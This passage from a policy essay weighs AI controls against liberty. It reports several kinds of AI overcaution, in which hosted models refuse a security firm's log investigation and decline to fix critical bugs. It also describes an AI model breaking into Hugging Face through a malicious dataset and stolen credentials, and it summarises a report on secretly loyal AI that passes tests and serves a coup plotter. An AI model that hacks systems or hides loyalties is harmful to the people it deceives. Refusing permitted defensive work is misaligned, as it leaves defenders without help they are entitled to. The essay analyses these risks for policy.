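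The case for resilience depends on two other assumptions that may not hold. The first is that there will be time to adapt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can do. The two computer scientists admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend promoting them, but cautiously, and want policymakers to be ready to change course.

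The case also depends on a competent government. Resilience requires Congress to fund it and many agencies to work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the United States has a poor record at this. They suspect that restrictions on AI companies are tempting partly because a president can impose them alone. This explains why resilience has had too little investment, but it also means the defenses may not be ready when a dangerous model comes out.

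### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack, although the company didn't yet know which model was responsible. The attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the software that processes uploads, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), this appeared to be among the first real attacks of its kind.

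Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The hosted models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. The company then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours a job it thought would usually take days.

White House adviser David Sacks used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical software bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Coin Center calls safety rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire".

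Hugging Face advised defenders to test a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The attack involved a closed model, so keeping its weights secret did not protect Hugging Face. Leicht observes that the most visible incidents so far have come from closed laboratories and the UK institute that tests their models. He thinks it would be dishonest to use this as an argument for open weights, because those organizations were just the first to have models capable of such attacks, and careless developers and criminals will have them later. He is right that the pattern can't last, but the incidents still count against the idea that a few trusted organizations can keep dangerous AI contained.

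The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had replied more generally to supporters of open weights a couple of weeks earlier, arguing that defenders need better models than attackers and need them first. If both get the same model on the same day, he says, attackers can do a great deal of damage while defenders are still making repairs. He adds that attackers used to be short of talent because most skilled people don't want to be criminals, but that AI removes this shortage for criminals who can pay for it.

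This argument is strong when applied to hacking, where a defender may need weeks to install a repair but an attacker may need only hours to exploit the flaw. Hugging Face managed with an open model, but only to investigate a break-in that had already happened. To prevent the break-in, it would have had to find and fix its two flaws before anyone else found them, and a head start might have helped. But Mowshowitz's argument also requires defenders to be able to use the better model, and the models Hugging Face tried first had refused to help.

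Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They differ from people like Mowshowitz mainly over how long restrictions should last and what happens when they end. The government can let a restriction expire if it has spent the extra time repairing hospital computers; otherwise, it will have the same reason to renew the restriction every time.

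### AI-enabled coups

Seizing a country has always required the help of many people. A general who sends troops against a parliament needs soldiers who will obey, and later needs officials to run the ministries. Coups can fail when enough of these people refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, examines what could happen if AI did the work of these soldiers and officials. It describes three ways a small group, or even one person, might take over an established democracy.

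- **Openly loyal AI.** A president or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. When he gives an illegal order, nobody is in a position to refuse it.
- **Secretly loyal AI.** The head of an AI company trains its models to serve him while appearing to serve their users. The army buys them, they pass its tests, and they later act on his instructions.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government are the only ones with AI that surpasses human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. They use it to gain power gradually until nobody can stop them.

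Exclusive access matters most to the concentration argument because AI controls could create it. If officials reserve the best model for an intelligence agency because they consider it too dangerous for anyone else, the agency's director could ask the model how to discredit opponents, find weaknesses in their computers or get around a court. Congress, judges and journalists would have only weaker models to help them notice and respond.

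The scenarios are forecasts that assume AI more capable than today's and much more willing to serve one person than a well-designed model should be. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar nevertheless consider the danger as serious as that of AI systems seizing power for themselves. If they are even roughly right, concentration of power is one of the catastrophes that AI policy has to prevent, so officials can't count every restriction on access as a gain for safety and treat the loss of liberty as someone else's responsibility.

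Several of the report's remedies are AI controls. Companies would write rules against helping with coups, apply them to the models their own leaders use, and let auditors look for secret loyalties. They would guard their systems against tampering and share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would oversee AI companies more closely, set rules for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

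These proposals support mandatory audits and strict security for weights, both of which many opponents of AI controls dislike. They also count against a single secret government project and long periods of exclusive access. They give only limited support to open weights. Outsiders can examine a published model for hidden loyalties, but someone planning a coup would use the best unpublished one. Giving Congress and the courts that same model at the same time would limit the plotter's advantage more than publishing an older one would.

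A reader of the report's summary on the forum LessWrong raised the good objection that leaders could use the fear of coups to put their own allies in charge of AI companies. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this easy to imagine, since Judge Lin found that officials had used a supposed security risk to punish a critic. Overseers therefore need to answer to different people from one another. Leicht wants to divide oversight among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators so that intelligence agencies don't control it alone. He would accept an imperfect law now because he expects one written after a crisis to give the president more power.

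### A proportionality test for two controls

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government may restrict a right. They ask whether the restriction has an important aim, whether it helps achieve it, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the loss. Etzioni's conditions for limiting privacy were similar. For AI controls, the last step has to include threats to liberty both from the people who would misuse a model and from those who would control it.

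Narayanan and Kapoor are most suspicious of a restriction when it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, when it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and when officials bypass the normal lawmaking process to impose it. They suggest that the more of these features a restriction has, the stronger its justification should be.

One possible control is a 90-day head start for defenders. When tests show that a new model is much better at hacking than anything already available, the developer gives it only to software maintainers, hospitals, power companies and other defenders who meet published criteria. After 90 days the restriction ends automatically, and the developer may release the model in any form.

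The aim is important, and the UK institute's results show that the danger is real. Whether 90 days would help depends on how fast defenders work. As a rough guide, Commey's formula for head starts, with the illustrative rates in his main example, gives defenders about a 42 percent chance of putting the model to use within 90 days. Doubling the head start to 180 days raises the chance to 59 percent. Doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 65 percent without making anyone else wait longer.

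Giving defenders money and staff is therefore a milder measure than a longer restriction, and the government should try it first. It can't fully replace the head start, because even a fast defender needs some time with the model before attackers get it. Most of the people who have to wait have done nothing wrong, but they wait only 90 days.

The more serious danger is that spies would be among the first users. If an intelligence agency gets a model before software maintainers do, it can break into systthat nobody has repaired. Maintainers should therefore get the model at least as early as the government does, and someone outside the executive branch should check who gets early access. With those conditions, plus a law from Congress and an end date that officials can't easily extend, the head start passes the test in the case of hacking. It would probably fail for a model that could help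 someone design a virus because, as Amodei pointed out, a vaccination campaign might take years.

A permanent ban on publishing the weights of any model above a set level of capability has an aim at least as important as the head start's, because it would cover biological weapons as well as hacking. It also has an advantage over the head start, since nobody can recall published weights if a danger turns up later.

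But the ban works only if nearly every developer in the world obeys a similar rule. Bostrom calls this the "unilateralist's curse," meaning that when many people can each take a risky step on their own, one of them probably will. If 20 laboratories could publish a dangerous model and each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 64 percent. An American ban would bind only American laboratories, so a criminal could still download a Chinese model.

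Milder measures are also available. A government could restrict only models with a particular dangerous ability, and lift the restriction once defenses were adequate. It could also secure the materials and machines an attacker needs. A permanent ban would still apply to a model that no longer posed much danger.

The loss of liberty would grow over time. Dissidents would have to reveal their plans to a provider or use increasingly outdated models, and customers could not leave the leading companies entirely. People inside those companies and their governments would have exclusive access to the strongest models for as long as they stayed ahead, which is one of the conditions for the coups that Forethought describes. The ban has at least two of the features that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, and on present evidence it fails the test.

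Different evidence could change this verdict. Suppose independent tests showed that a model would let one person make a disease that could kill millions, using materials anyone can buy, and that vaccines were years away. If the United States, China and the other countries with capable laboratories agreed to keep such models' weights private, a ban on publishing them could be justified until the defenses were ready. The agreement would also have to limit how the companies and governments holding the model used it, and give outside inspectors the power to check.
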